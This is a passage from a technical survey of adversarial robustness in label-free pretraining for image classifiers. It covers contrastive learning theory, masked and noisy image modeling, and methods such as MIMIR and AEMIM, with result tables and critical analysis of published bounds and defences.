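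The advantage doesn't extend to pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself. Gowal and colleagues expected BYORL to do especially well there because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, but BYORL compared with UAT-FT much as it had on CIFAR-10. They suspect that matching two strongly augmented views becomes too difficult when combined with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and found that weaker colour distortion helped slightly on CIFAR-10.

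On ImageNet, BYORL reached 45.44% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using a linear classifier trained on all the labels. The paper lists 39.7% for ordinary supervised adversarial training and 47.00% for the best supervised method at the time. These figures are hard to compare directly because BYORL used a ResNet-50 four times the standard width, trained on 128 TPU cores, and the 39.7% comes from a weaker attack than the one used on BYORL. Testing a supervised network of the same size with the same attacks would show how much of the difference comes from pretraining without labels.

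The effect of having few labels is easier to measure because the encoder stays the same. With 10% of the ImageNet labels, BYORL's robust accuracy fell from 45.44% to 41.58%, and with 1% it fell to 31.57%. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the labels had been enough to reach peak performance, but 1% of ImageNet's labels is only about 13 images for each of its 1,000 classes. Ordinary supervised training on 1% of the labels reaches 25.4% accuracy on clean images, which is lower than BYORL's accuracy under attack.

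## What has been proved about adversarial contrastive learning?

In experiments, pseudo-labels gave most of the robustness of true labels. Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can do this in a simple statistical model, but their proof covers self-training with pseudo-labels, not contrastive learning. Later theorems on contrastive learning link a low adversarial loss in pretraining to a robust classifier. These theorems rest on assumptions that real pretraining doesn't meet, and the guarantees that can be calculated are too loose to be informative for networks of the usual size.

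### Why unlabelled images could be enough

Carmon and colleagues use a model from earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues. An "image" is a list of $d$ numbers, its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$x=y\,\mu+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad \|\mu\|^2=d,\qquad \sigma^2=\sqrt{n_0d}.$$

If every component of $\mu$ is 1, each number in an image averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, but much larger noise hides the difference. A simple rule averages $y_ix_i$ over the labelled images to get a vector $\theta$, then classifies a new image $x$ by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. The constant $n_0$ is roughly the number of labels this rule needs to do clearly better than guessing.

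An attacker who can change each number by up to $\epsilon$ lowers the correct class's score by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $\theta$'s components. If $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the error rates are

$$\text{clean error}=Q\Big(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\Big),\qquad \text{robust error}=Q\Big(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\Big).$$

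Self-training first learns $\theta$ from the labelled images, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled images, and then averages again over the pseudo-labelled images. The table lists the theorems' guarantees, where $g=\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. The upper bounds on the error hold when $g$ exceeds a fixed constant.

| Training data | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| $n_0$ labelled images | Clean error of at most 1/3 |
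| At most $n_0\,g/(8\log d)$ labelled images, any learning method | Robust error of almost 1/2 or more |
| $4n_0\,g$ labelled images | Robust error of at most 0.1% |
| $n_0$ labelled and $288n_0\,g$ unlabelled images | Robust error of at most 0.1% |

When $g$ is large, robust accuracy needs many more images than clean accuracy, but the additional images don't need labels.

Take $n_0=10$, $d=100{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, which makes the noise level $\sigma$ about 32. The formulas then give these approximate error rates.

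| Training data | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled images | 16% | 84% |
| 100 labelled images | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled images | Below 0.01% | 0.01% |

With ten labels, each component of $\theta$ has a mean of 1 and noise of about 10. The classifier gets 84% of clean images right because it combines weak evidence from 100,000 components. But the attacker can exploit every component, including those that are almost pure noise. The attack lowers the argument of $Q$ from 1 to −1, so most predictions become wrong.

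The first classifier mislabels 16% of the unlabelled images. Averaging over them gives about $(1-2\times0.16)\,\mu = 0.68\,\mu$ plus noise. The wrong pseudo-labels shorten the vector but barely change its direction, and only the direction affects the predictions. With 1,000 images, the noise in each component falls from 10 to 1. The general proof works the same way, showing that the factor in front of $\mu$ is very likely to be at least 1/6 and that the noise shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

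The argument assumes that the two classes are mirror images of each other and that the noise is independent across components. It also requires a first classifier that is better than guessing, and unlabelled images from the same two classes. Carmon and colleagues show that if only one in ten unlabelled images is relevant, self-training needs ten times as many relevant images as it would if all were relevant, and therefore 100 times as many images in total.

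A more important simplification is that clean and robust accuracy don't conflict in the model. Both improve as $\theta$ turns towards $\mu$. Ordinary neural networks can exceed 90% clean accuracy with no robust accuracy, so the model describes a shortage of data but not the tendency of training to rely on fragile features.

The impossibility result is also weak at these sizes. In the example, it rules out only training sets with no labels. With the same $n_0$ and $\epsilon$, it rules out learning from ten labels only if each image has more than about 50 million numbers, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. The gap in the second table therefore comes from one learning rule, and a better rule might need fewer labels.

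Carmon and colleagues note that other techniques, such as principal component analysis, can also use the unlabelled data. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, which is close to $\mu$ when there are enough images. Labels would then be needed only to decide which end of that direction belongs to which class. Within this model, this is the closest analogue of label-free pretraining followed by a small classifier.

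### From contrastive loss to classification

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove a direct link between the two stages. In their model, a positive pair $x,x^+$ consists of two independent images from one randomly chosen class. The negative $x^-$ comes from a second randomly chosen class, which may be the same one. The adversarial contrastive risk of an encoder $f$ is

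$$R_{\text{con}}(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\ell$ is convex and decreasing. Examples are the logistic loss $\ell(v)=\log_2(1+e^{-v})$, which is InfoNCE with a single negative, up to scaling, and the hinge loss $\ell(v)=\max(0,1-v)$.

For classification, Zou and Liu use a "mean classifier". It stores the average feature vector $m_c$ of each class's clean images and gives class $c$ the score $m_c\cdot f(x)$. Its adversarial risk, averaged over all tasks with two different classes, is

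$$R_{\text{cls}}(f)=\mathbb E_{c\neq c'}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim c}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(m_c-m_{c'})\big)\Big].$$

Let $\hat f$ be the encoder with the lowest adversarial contrastive loss on $M$ training triples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every encoder $f$ of the same architecture satisfies

$$R_{\text{cls}}(\hat f)\le\frac{R_{\text{con}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)}{1-\tau}+\frac{C_M}{1-\tau}.$$

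Here $\tau$ is the probability that the negative belongs to the same class as $x$, and $C_M$ allows for the limited training data.

The core of the proof is short. Fix an attacked image $x'$ and average over all possible $x^+$ and $x^-$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average, by Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\ge\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(m_{c^+}-m_{c^-})\big).$$

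The right-hand side is the mean classifier's loss on $x'$. The two classes coincide in a fraction $\tau$ of cases, so $m_{c^+}-m_{c^-}=0$ and the loss is $\ell(0)$ for any encoder. The remaining cases contribute $(1-\tau)R_{\text{cls}}$, and rearranging gives the bound without $C_M$. The $C_M$ term then comes from a standard argument about sampling error.

Both losses have $\ell(0)=1$, and ten equally common classes give $\tau=0.1$. If $R_{\text{con}}$ is 0.4, the first term is $(0.4-0.1)/0.9\approx0.33$. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least 1, so ignoring the sampling term, at most about a third of images could be misclassified under attack in an average two-class task. A constant encoder has $R_{\text{con}}=1$, which gives an uninformative bound of 1.

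The sampling term depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random plus and minus signs. For a fully connected network with $D$ layers and $P$ weights, Zou and Liu obtain

$$C_M=O\Big(K\eta\sqrt{\frac{D\,P}{M}}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{M}}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $B$ its maximum. The factor $K$ grows with the size of the inputs and with the square of the product of the layers' norms. The perturbation budget enters $K$ only through the sum of the largest pixel value and $\epsilon$. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 therefore raises $K$ by just 3%.

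### Does the bound apply to real pretraining?

The bound is vacuous for a network the size of a ResNet-18. With 18 layers, 11 million weights and 50,000 training triples, the first square root is about 63. Making $K$ small doesn't help. The argument of the loss can't exceed $K/2$, so the hinge loss can fall at most $K/2$ below its trivial value of 1, while the sampling term adds about $63K$ times a hidden constant. If that constant is 1, the bound can drop below 1 only with more than about 800 million independent triples. The constant is probably larger, since one step of the proof multiplies by 32. This comparison is rough because a ResNet isn't fully connected.

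Additional negatives make the guarantee worse, even though SimCLR needs large batches in practice. Zou and Liu's extension to $k$ negatives divides by the probability that none of them shares the class of $x$, which is about $0.9^k$ on CIFAR-10. A batch of 512 images gives each view about 1,000 negatives, so the probability is about $10^{-46}$, and dividing by it multiplies the sampling term by about $10^{46}$.

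The theorem also leaves out augmentation. It assumes $x$ and $x^+$ are different photographs from the same class, but SimCLR uses two crops of one photograph. Averaging over crops of one cat photograph gives the mean for that photograph instead of the mean for cats, so the step from contrastive loss to the mean classifier fails. If augmented images were treated as the data, the guarantee would cover attacks on those images but not on ordinary test photographs. The theorem therefore can't explain why strong augmentation helps on clean images or why it harms robustness.

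The theorem partly explains what happens under a linear probe. It shows that the mean classifier can be robust even though it is built using only clean labelled images. An ordinary linear probe instead chooses its weights by minimising the clean classification loss, and it may rely on less stable features than the class means do.

Zou and Liu tested two practical suggestions from their theory on CIFAR-10, using a network with two convolutional layers. One was to penalise the norms of the layers. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), a small penalty raised the mean classifier's robust accuracy from 67.67% to 69.25%, but the largest penalty gave 67.65%. The other was to average the features of several positives and several negatives before computing the loss, which tightens the bound. Averaging over more samples gave higher robust accuracy, but it requires knowing that several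 images belong to the same class, which is information that labels provide.

### Why a clean linear probe can stay robust

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* makes stronger assumptions about the images in order to describe the features themselves. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) assume that each image is a rotated, slightly noisy mixture of a few active features out of many possible ones. They study a two-layer network whose hidden nodes ignore weak signals. A node is "purified" if it responds to only one feature.

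Purification limits the features an attacker can exploit. Suppose ten features are active. If each node responds to one feature, the attack can work only through those ten. If each node mixes nine features, the active nodes can expose up to 90. The damage grows with the square root of the number of exposed features, so mixing can make it about three times as large.

The researchers prove that many networks minimise the clean contrastive loss without having purified nodes, and that the adversarial loss favours purified ones. In contrastive learning, this effect comes almost entirely from negative pairs, meaning pairs of different images. Two views of one image have the same inactive features, so if an attack activates one in the first view, its value is multiplied by zero from the second view and the similarity does not change. A different image may have that feature active, in which case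 the attack does change the similarity.

They also prove that a classifier trained on clean images stays robust if pretraining has purified every node and the new task uses the same underlying features. With clean pretraining, some equally good encoders lead to much less robust classifiers. The proof compares optimal solutions and holds part of the network fixed, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find a purified encoder.

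Experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 follow the predicted pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255, with the encoder frozen.

| Pretraining | Linear classifier | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 95.5 | 0.1 |
| Clean | Adversarial | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| RoCL | Clean | 83.1 | 39.3 |
| RoCL | Adversarial | 80.7 | 46.2 |

Adversarial training of the last layer can't compensate for a fragile encoder, though it still adds seven points to RoCL. The theorem doesn't predict this gain because it describes only how the damage scales. Xing and colleagues cite first-layer filters that contain fewer colours after adversarial pretraining as direct evidence of purification, but this is weak evidence about the deeper layers.

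*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for training with labels. On structured data containing robust and non-robust features, standard training converges to a network that relies on the non-robust features, while adversarial training learns the robust ones. The proof follows the training process rather than comparing optimal solutions.

### Bounds based on feature stability

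*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves two theorems that bound a linear predictor's robustness by the robustness of its representation. One covers various losses and tasks, and the other covers classification. The theorems don't depend on how the encoder was trained, so they apply to contrastive learning, BYOL and a student with a clean teacher. They don't show that any of these methods produces stable features.

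Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, try to connect stability with the pretraining loss. Like Zou and Liu, they assume that positives are different images of the same class. One of their bounds has the form

$$R_{\text{adv}}\le\sqrt{R_{\text{clean}}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{\Delta}\big),$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ averages the square root of the classification loss under attack, $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\Delta$ measures how much the overall distribution of features changes under attack. They then bound $R_{\text{clean}}$ by the clean InfoNCE loss plus a correction, and use the largest $\Delta$ that any attack can cause.

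As printed, this inequality can't hold in general, because $\Delta$ doesn't depend on which image belongs to which class. Suppose an encoder maps all cats to one point and all dogs to another, and an attack can move any image to either point. Swapping the two classes leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so $\Delta=0$. A confident classifier makes $R_{\text{clean}}$ almost zero, yet no classifier can do better than guessing under this attack. Even the largest $\Delta$ over all attacks is only 1 in this example. Comparing the distributions class by class would avoid the problem.

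Another of their bounds adds the adversarial InfoNCE loss, which is high when such swaps are possible, to a measure of the change in distribution multiplied by $1/\tau+e^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is now the temperature. The multiplier is 9.4 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1. Their allowance for limited data is also too large to be informative, because for 11 million weights and 50,000 training examples it includes a term of about 25,000 times a logarithm.

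The experiments are more useful than the numerical guarantees. Tran and colleagues combined clean and adversarial InfoNCE losses and, with a linear probe on CIFAR-10, reached 84.44% clean accuracy and 40.91% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 76.35% and 38.52% for their RoCL baseline. They then added a small network trained to distinguish clean features from attacked ones and a technique that makes the clean loss less sensitive to changes in the weights, which together raised the results only to 85.08% and 41.69%. Most of the improvement over RoCL was therefore present without these two additions.

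### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof about a finished classifier, regardless of how it was trained. Carmon and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no perturbation below a certain length can change the answer. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

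Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8% for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Training used random noise instead of adversarial attacks, and pseudo-labels instead of a contrastive loss. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reported a gain in certified accuracy for label-free pretraining with MoCo v2.

### Which observed facts do the theorems explain?

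The Gaussian model explains why training tolerates wrong pseudo-labels. Errors that don't favour a particular direction mostly cancel. Uesato and colleagues mislabelled half of their images at random, but their dataset had ten classes, so the correct label was still the most common one for each class. With two classes, mislabelling half of the images at random would remove the signal completely.

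The sampling term in Zou and Liu's bound grows with the layers' norms, which may explain why DeACL depends so much on weight decay. But the bound is too loose to predict the size of any such effect, and penalizing the norms brought only small gains in most of Zou and Liu's tests.

The role of negatives remains unclear. In the model used by Xing and colleagues, negatives drive purification. This fits the poor results of BYOL and SimSiam under untargeted attacks, but SimSiam with targeted attacks, BYORL with enough attack steps and DeACL's student all became robust without negatives. So purification through negatives may be one way to obtain robust features, but it can't be the only one.

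The results on CIFAR-100 are harder to reconcile with the theory. Only 1% of random negatives there share the image's class, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10, so false negatives weaken Zou and Liu's bound less. Yet label-free training falls further behind supervised training on CIFAR-100. Their main theorem covers the average two-class task, whereas a CIFAR-100 classifier must choose among 100 classes, many of them similar.

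The contrastive theorems also assume that the pretraining attack finds the worst perturbation, or one very close to it. Real training uses a limited number of PGD steps and may find a much weaker one, which could explain why BYORL needed so many steps.

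## Does masked image modeling make vision transformers robust?

Masked image modeling doesn't compare images with one another, so the theorems on contrastive learning don't apply to it. On its own, it leaves a vision transformer with close to zero accuracy under AutoAttack, even at small perturbation budgets. But it provides a much better starting point for adversarial training than random weights, and including attacks in pretraining improves that starting point a little more.

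### Reconstructing hidden patches

The best-known method is the masked autoencoder (MAE). For an image $x$ and a mask $M$ that is 1 at hidden pixels and 0 elsewhere, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIM}}=\big\|M\odot\big(g(f((1-M)\odot x))-x\big)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. MAE hides 75% of the patches. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer with 87 million weights, divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches, so it sees 49 and has to predict the other 147. The encoder processes only the visible patches, which saves computation. The decoder, a smaller transformer, takes their features and a placeholder for each hidden patch, and outputs pixels. After pretraining, researchers normally discard the decoder, add a classification layer and fine-tune the whole network with labels.

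Other methods keep the masks but change the reconstruction target. In BEiT, a separate pretrained network assigns each patch an entry from a fixed codebook, and the transformer predicts the entries for the hidden patches. PeCo does the same with a codebook designed to group patches that look alike to people. MaskFeat predicts a summary of the edge directions in each patch.

### Does predicting pixels make a network more fragile?

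Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared these targets in ViT-B/16 networks in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*. They fine-tuned each network on clean ImageNet photographs and attacked it with very small perturbations. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, is included for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining | Target | Clean | 20-step PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | 20-step PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
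|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labels | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 | Another view | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | Codebook entries | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | Codebook entries | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE | Pixels | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Under PGD at 0.5/255, MAE is 17 points less accurate than PeCo, but under AutoAttack the gap is only 2.3 points. At 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, AutoAttack fools all five networks almost every time. The target therefore affects how easily PGD succeeds, but none of these targets produces a robust network.

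Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's weakness to the spatial frequencies it relies on. To predict exact pixels, a network has to learn fine details, which are carried by higher frequencies and contribute little to recognising the object. Adversarial perturbations usually consist of medium and high frequencies, so a network that relies on these is easier to fool.

Two measurements fit this account. MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks when the group removed the medium and high frequencies from test photographs, and the gradients of its classification loss were larger at those frequencies. But MAE and the codebook methods differ in more than their targets. The group also found that attacks disturbed MAE's last three layers unusually strongly, and suspects that these layers change more during fine-tuning.

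A better test changes only MAE's target. The group added a second loss that compares the reconstruction with the original photograph in the feature space of a small pretrained transformer. At 1/255, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy rose slightly to 83.9%. This supports the claim that the target matters, although the effect is small under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

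### Filling the high frequencies at test time

The group's defence adds a learned pattern to the medium and high frequencies of every test image. It first sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters by their features and learns one pattern per cluster, using labels and clean images. At test time, it finds the cluster centre $c_k$ closest to the image's features and computes

$$x_{\text{p}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x)+m\cdot p_k\big),$$

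where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $p_k$ the cluster's pattern and $m$ a mask that protects the low frequencies. The network classifies both $x$ and $x_{\text{p}}$ and adds their class scores. The idea is that the pattern occupies the frequencies that an attacker would otherwise use.

At 1/255, this raised MAE's accuracy under PGD from 1.9% to 69.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was only 15.9%. The 53-point gap suggests that the defence mostly stops PGD from finding adversarial examples without removing them.

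Part of the problem is that the choice of cluster has no gradient. When the group used a differentiable version, accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack. They conclude that obstructed gradients don't explain the robustness, because accuracy stayed high and even rose under the Carlini-Wagner attack, from 56.8% to 68.6%. But the Carlini-Wagner attack did worse with more gradient information, so it probably wasn't working properly.

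The patterns might also reveal the correct class. The defence has as many clusters as ImageNet has classes, and each pattern is trained to make the network classify the images in its cluster correctly. If a cluster contains mostly one class, its pattern could bias the network towards that class however the attacker changes an image, as long as the image stays in that cluster. Testing each pattern on images from other clusters would show whether this happens.

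The choice of frequencies gives the frequency account some support, because patterns restricted to low and medium frequencies gave 2.6% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. However, the defence also raised the ordinary supervised network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.1% to 11.9%, so most of its benefit isn't specific to networks trained to predict pixels.

### Noise instead of masks

*Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes noisy image modeling, which replaces the mask with random noise. The network receives $x+\sigma\eta$, where $x$ is the clean image and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and reconstructs all of $x$. The noise level $\sigma$ varies between images, around 75 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so that the decoder learns to remove noise of different strengths.

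After fine-tuning on clean images, the pretrained encoder is slightly more robust than MAE's under single-step FGSM at 4/255, with 31.66% accuracy against 28.29%, but AutoAttack reduces both to zero. The method's main advantage comes from keeping the decoder. At test time, a defence called De³ adds noise to the incoming image, removes it with the pretrained encoder and decoder, and passes the result to a separate classifier:

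$$y=c\big(g(f(x'+\sigma\eta))\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the possibly attacked image and $c$ is the classifier. To train $c$, You and colleagues start from the pretrained encoder and fine-tune it on images cleaned in the same way. They tested ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at 4/255, with these results in percent.

| Pretraining | Cleaning at test time | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | None | 83.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
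| MAE | Hide 75% of patches and refill them | 44.96 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
| Noise | None | 82.58 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Noise | De³, $\sigma=70$ | 78.68 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| Noise | De³, $\sigma=140$ | 70.69 | 39.82 | 33.70 |

Masks work badly for cleaning because MAE can't restore enough of the hidden content for accurate classification. With noise instead of masks, the user can trade clean accuracy for robustness by changing the noise level $\sigma$, without retraining.

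At $\sigma=140$, De³ was about as robust as the group's own adversarially trained network, which started from MAE and reached 34.56% under AutoAttack. But that network had only 20 epochs of adversarial training, and the authors acknowledge that longer, more careful training gives better results. Other groups have since reported about 50% for the same architecture at the same budget.

### Does the cleaning step survive an informed attacker?

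You et al. used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages gradients over several draws of the noise. Accuracy was 11 points lower than under PGD at $\sigma=70$ and 6 points lower at $\sigma=140$, so a substantial part of the gain remains when the attack accounts for the randomness. Their main experiments don't include an attack designed for De³, and averaging over more draws or running more steps might lower accuracy further.

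The paper argues that cleaning works because noise overwhelms the perturbation. With $\sigma=70$, the noise on each pixel value is 17.5 times the largest change the attacker can make. This comparison is misleading because the noise is random from pixel to pixel, while the attacker coordinates changes across all 150,528 values in the image. A perturbation of 4 on every value has a Euclidean length of $4\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx1{,}550$. The noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 70, so the perturbation is about 22 times larger than the noise along the perturbation's direction.

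The noise therefore can't hide the perturbation. If cleaning works, the decoder must be removing patterns that don't resemble parts of a photograph. An attacker who knows the decoder can search for patterns that it keeps, such as faint textures from another class. The same calculation rules out a useful certificate from randomised smoothing at this budget. Even at $\sigma=140$, the classifier would have to give the same answer on all but about one in $10^{28}$ noisy copies.

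### How MIMIR puts the attack into pretraining

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, attack the image before the network reconstructs it. For each batch, their program hides 75% of the patches at random and perturbs the visible ones, using a single PGD step that raises the reconstruction error. The encoder turns the perturbed patches into features $z$, from which the decoder has to reconstruct the clean image. The training loss is

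$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIMIR}}=\big\|g(f(x+\delta))-x\big\|^2+\lambda\,I(x+\delta,\,z),$$

with the masks left out of the notation. After 800 epochs, the group discards the decoder, adds a classification layer and runs supervised adversarial training on the whole network. MIMIR needs no cleaning step at test time, so AutoAttack can be applied to it in the ordinary way.

The last term penalises mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the perturbed input. It is hard to compute for images, so the program uses a substitute called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Roughly, this is high when similar inputs have similar features. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, has to be chosen carefully. With a small transformer on CIFAR-10, $\lambda=0.00001$ gave 47.60% accuracy under PGD after fine-tuning, but $\lambda=0.001$ gave 43.17%, less than with no penalty.

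To justify the penalty, Xu and colleagues split the information in the features into a part about the clean image and a part about the perturbation. If the two are independent, then

$$I(x+\delta,z)\ge I(x,z)+I(\delta,z).$$

The paper writes this as an equality, which doesn't hold in general, but the inequality is enough for the argument. Reconstruction keeps $I(x,z)$ high, so lowering the left-hand side leaves less room for information about the perturbation. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because the attack computes $\delta$ from $x$. The paper treats this assumption as mild for universal perturbations, but MIMIR trains on perturbations made for individual images.

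### MIMIR on ImageNet

The next table compares MIMIR with results from other groups, in percent accuracy at 4/255. ViT-S is a smaller transformer with 22 million weights, and APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adapts its step size. Every network had 300 epochs of adversarial training.

| Network | Before adversarial training | Attack in adversarial training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
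| ViT-S | No MIMIR | 3-step PGD | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| ViT-S | MIMIR | 3-step PGD | 71.52 | 45.90 |
| ViT-S | Clean pretraining | 2-step APGD | 69.22 | 44.04 |
| ViT-S | MIMIR | 2-step APGD | 71.00 | 46.10 |
| ViT-B | No MIMIR | 3-step PGD | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | MIMIR | 3-step PGD | 76.98 | 53.84 |
| ViT-B | Clean pretraining | 2-step APGD | 74.10 | 50.30 |
| ViT-B | MIMIR | 2-step APGD | 76.32 | 54.28 |

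MIMIR improves robust accuracy by about two points for ViT-S and four for ViT-B, and also raises clean accuracy. ViT-S gains even more under a type of attack not used in training. Under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 2.0, its accuracy is 49.12% with MIMIR and 37.52% with clean pretraining.

The advantage nearly disappears in other architectures. MIMIR's results under AutoAttack were within about 0.6 points of the best earlier ones on transformers with convolutional first layers, on the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and on Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows. This difference is smaller than the sampling error on the 5,000 test images. The Swin networks had shorter adversarial training with MIMIR than without it, so the pretraining may at least save time for them.

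Xu and colleagues also designed two attacks against MIMIR. The first adds the mutual information to the loss that PGD maximizes, which lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The second moves the features as far as possible from those of the clean image. It was much weaker than ordinary PGD, probably because it ignores the label. These results add little to the AutoAttack figures. The table for these attacks lists ViT-S at 54.56% under ordinary PGD on ImageNet, but another table in the paper lists 42.44% for what appears to be the same training procedure.

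### AEMIM trains on clean and attacked images together

*AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses attacks mainly to make the pretraining task harder. The network reconstructs each image twice, once from its visible patches and once from attacked copies of those patches, and the two losses have equal weight. Clean and attacked images pass through separate normalisation layers. After pretraining, *AEMIM* discards the layers for attacked images and fine-tunes the network on clean images.

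The attack takes two PGD steps with a budget of 2/255. It doesn't use the reconstruction error, but maximises the distance between the encoder's features for the attacked and clean patches:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where the encoder sees the same visible patches in both cases and the subscripts show which normalisation layers it uses.

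When Xiang and colleagues attacked the reconstruction error instead, the network became much better at reconstructing attacked images than clean ones. They conclude that this attack interferes too strongly with the original task. But an attack should make reconstruction harder, so there may be another explanation. To raise the error, the attack compares the output with the hidden patches, so the perturbation it adds to the visible patches depends on what the hidden ones contain. The network could learn to read this information from the perturbation. An attack on the encoder's features uses only visible patches, so it can't reveal the hidden content this way. MIMIR attacks the reconstruction error and might have the same problem.

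AEMIM's experiments mostly measure accuracy on clean images and on unusual ones, such as sketches, paintings and blurred photographs. With ViT-B/16 and 800 epochs of pretraining, AEMIM raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.3% to 83.8% and the average score on four collections of unusual images from 41.5 to 44.0.

AEMIM's gains against adversarial attacks are small and depend on the perturbation size. Under single-step FGSM at 1/255, it reached 44.3% accuracy, compared with 42.8% for an MAE pretrained for twice as many epochs, but at 8/255 it was slightly behind, at 32.1% to 33.0%. Under 20-step PGD at about 0.5/255, it led 16.0% to 11.9%. Its developers didn't report AutoAttack results, and they describe AEMIM as less robust than adversarially trained networks.

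AdPE, included in Qi and Shah's survey, also makes reconstruction harder. It perturbs information about the patches' relative positions and leaves the pixels unchanged.

Robustness to damaged images is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) found in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* that a fine-tuned MAE still classifies well when images are blurred or partly covered. But in the tests by Huang's group, AutoAttack reduced a fine-tuned MAE's accuracy to zero with pixel changes of a single intensity level.

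### What comes from pretraining and what from fine-tuning?

MIMIR tests its procedure by adding one part at a time, which makes it possible to estimate what each part contributes. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-S on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Pretraining | Adversarial fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| Supervised, clean images | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 67.04 | 33.70 |
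| MAE, clean images | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| MIMIR | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 71.02 | 37.22 |
| MIMIR | 2-step PGD, 100 epochs | 70.78 | 38.16 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD, 100 epochs | 68.78 | 42.86 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD, 300 epochs | 71.00 | 46.10 |

Robust accuracy rises by 14.7 points from the first row to the last. Ordinary MAE pretraining adds 4.2 of these points, and the attack and penalty in MIMIR add 1.6. The other 8.9 come from stronger and longer adversarial fine-tuning. MAE also does better than supervised pretraining on clean images, so reconstruction is useful preparation even though it gives no robustness by itself.

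Without the penalty, adversarial pretraining followed by one-step fine-tuning reached only 19.32%, because the network had learned to resist little beyond the one-step attack. Two-step fine-tuning raised this to 36.90%, 1.3 points below MIMIR with the same fine-tuning.

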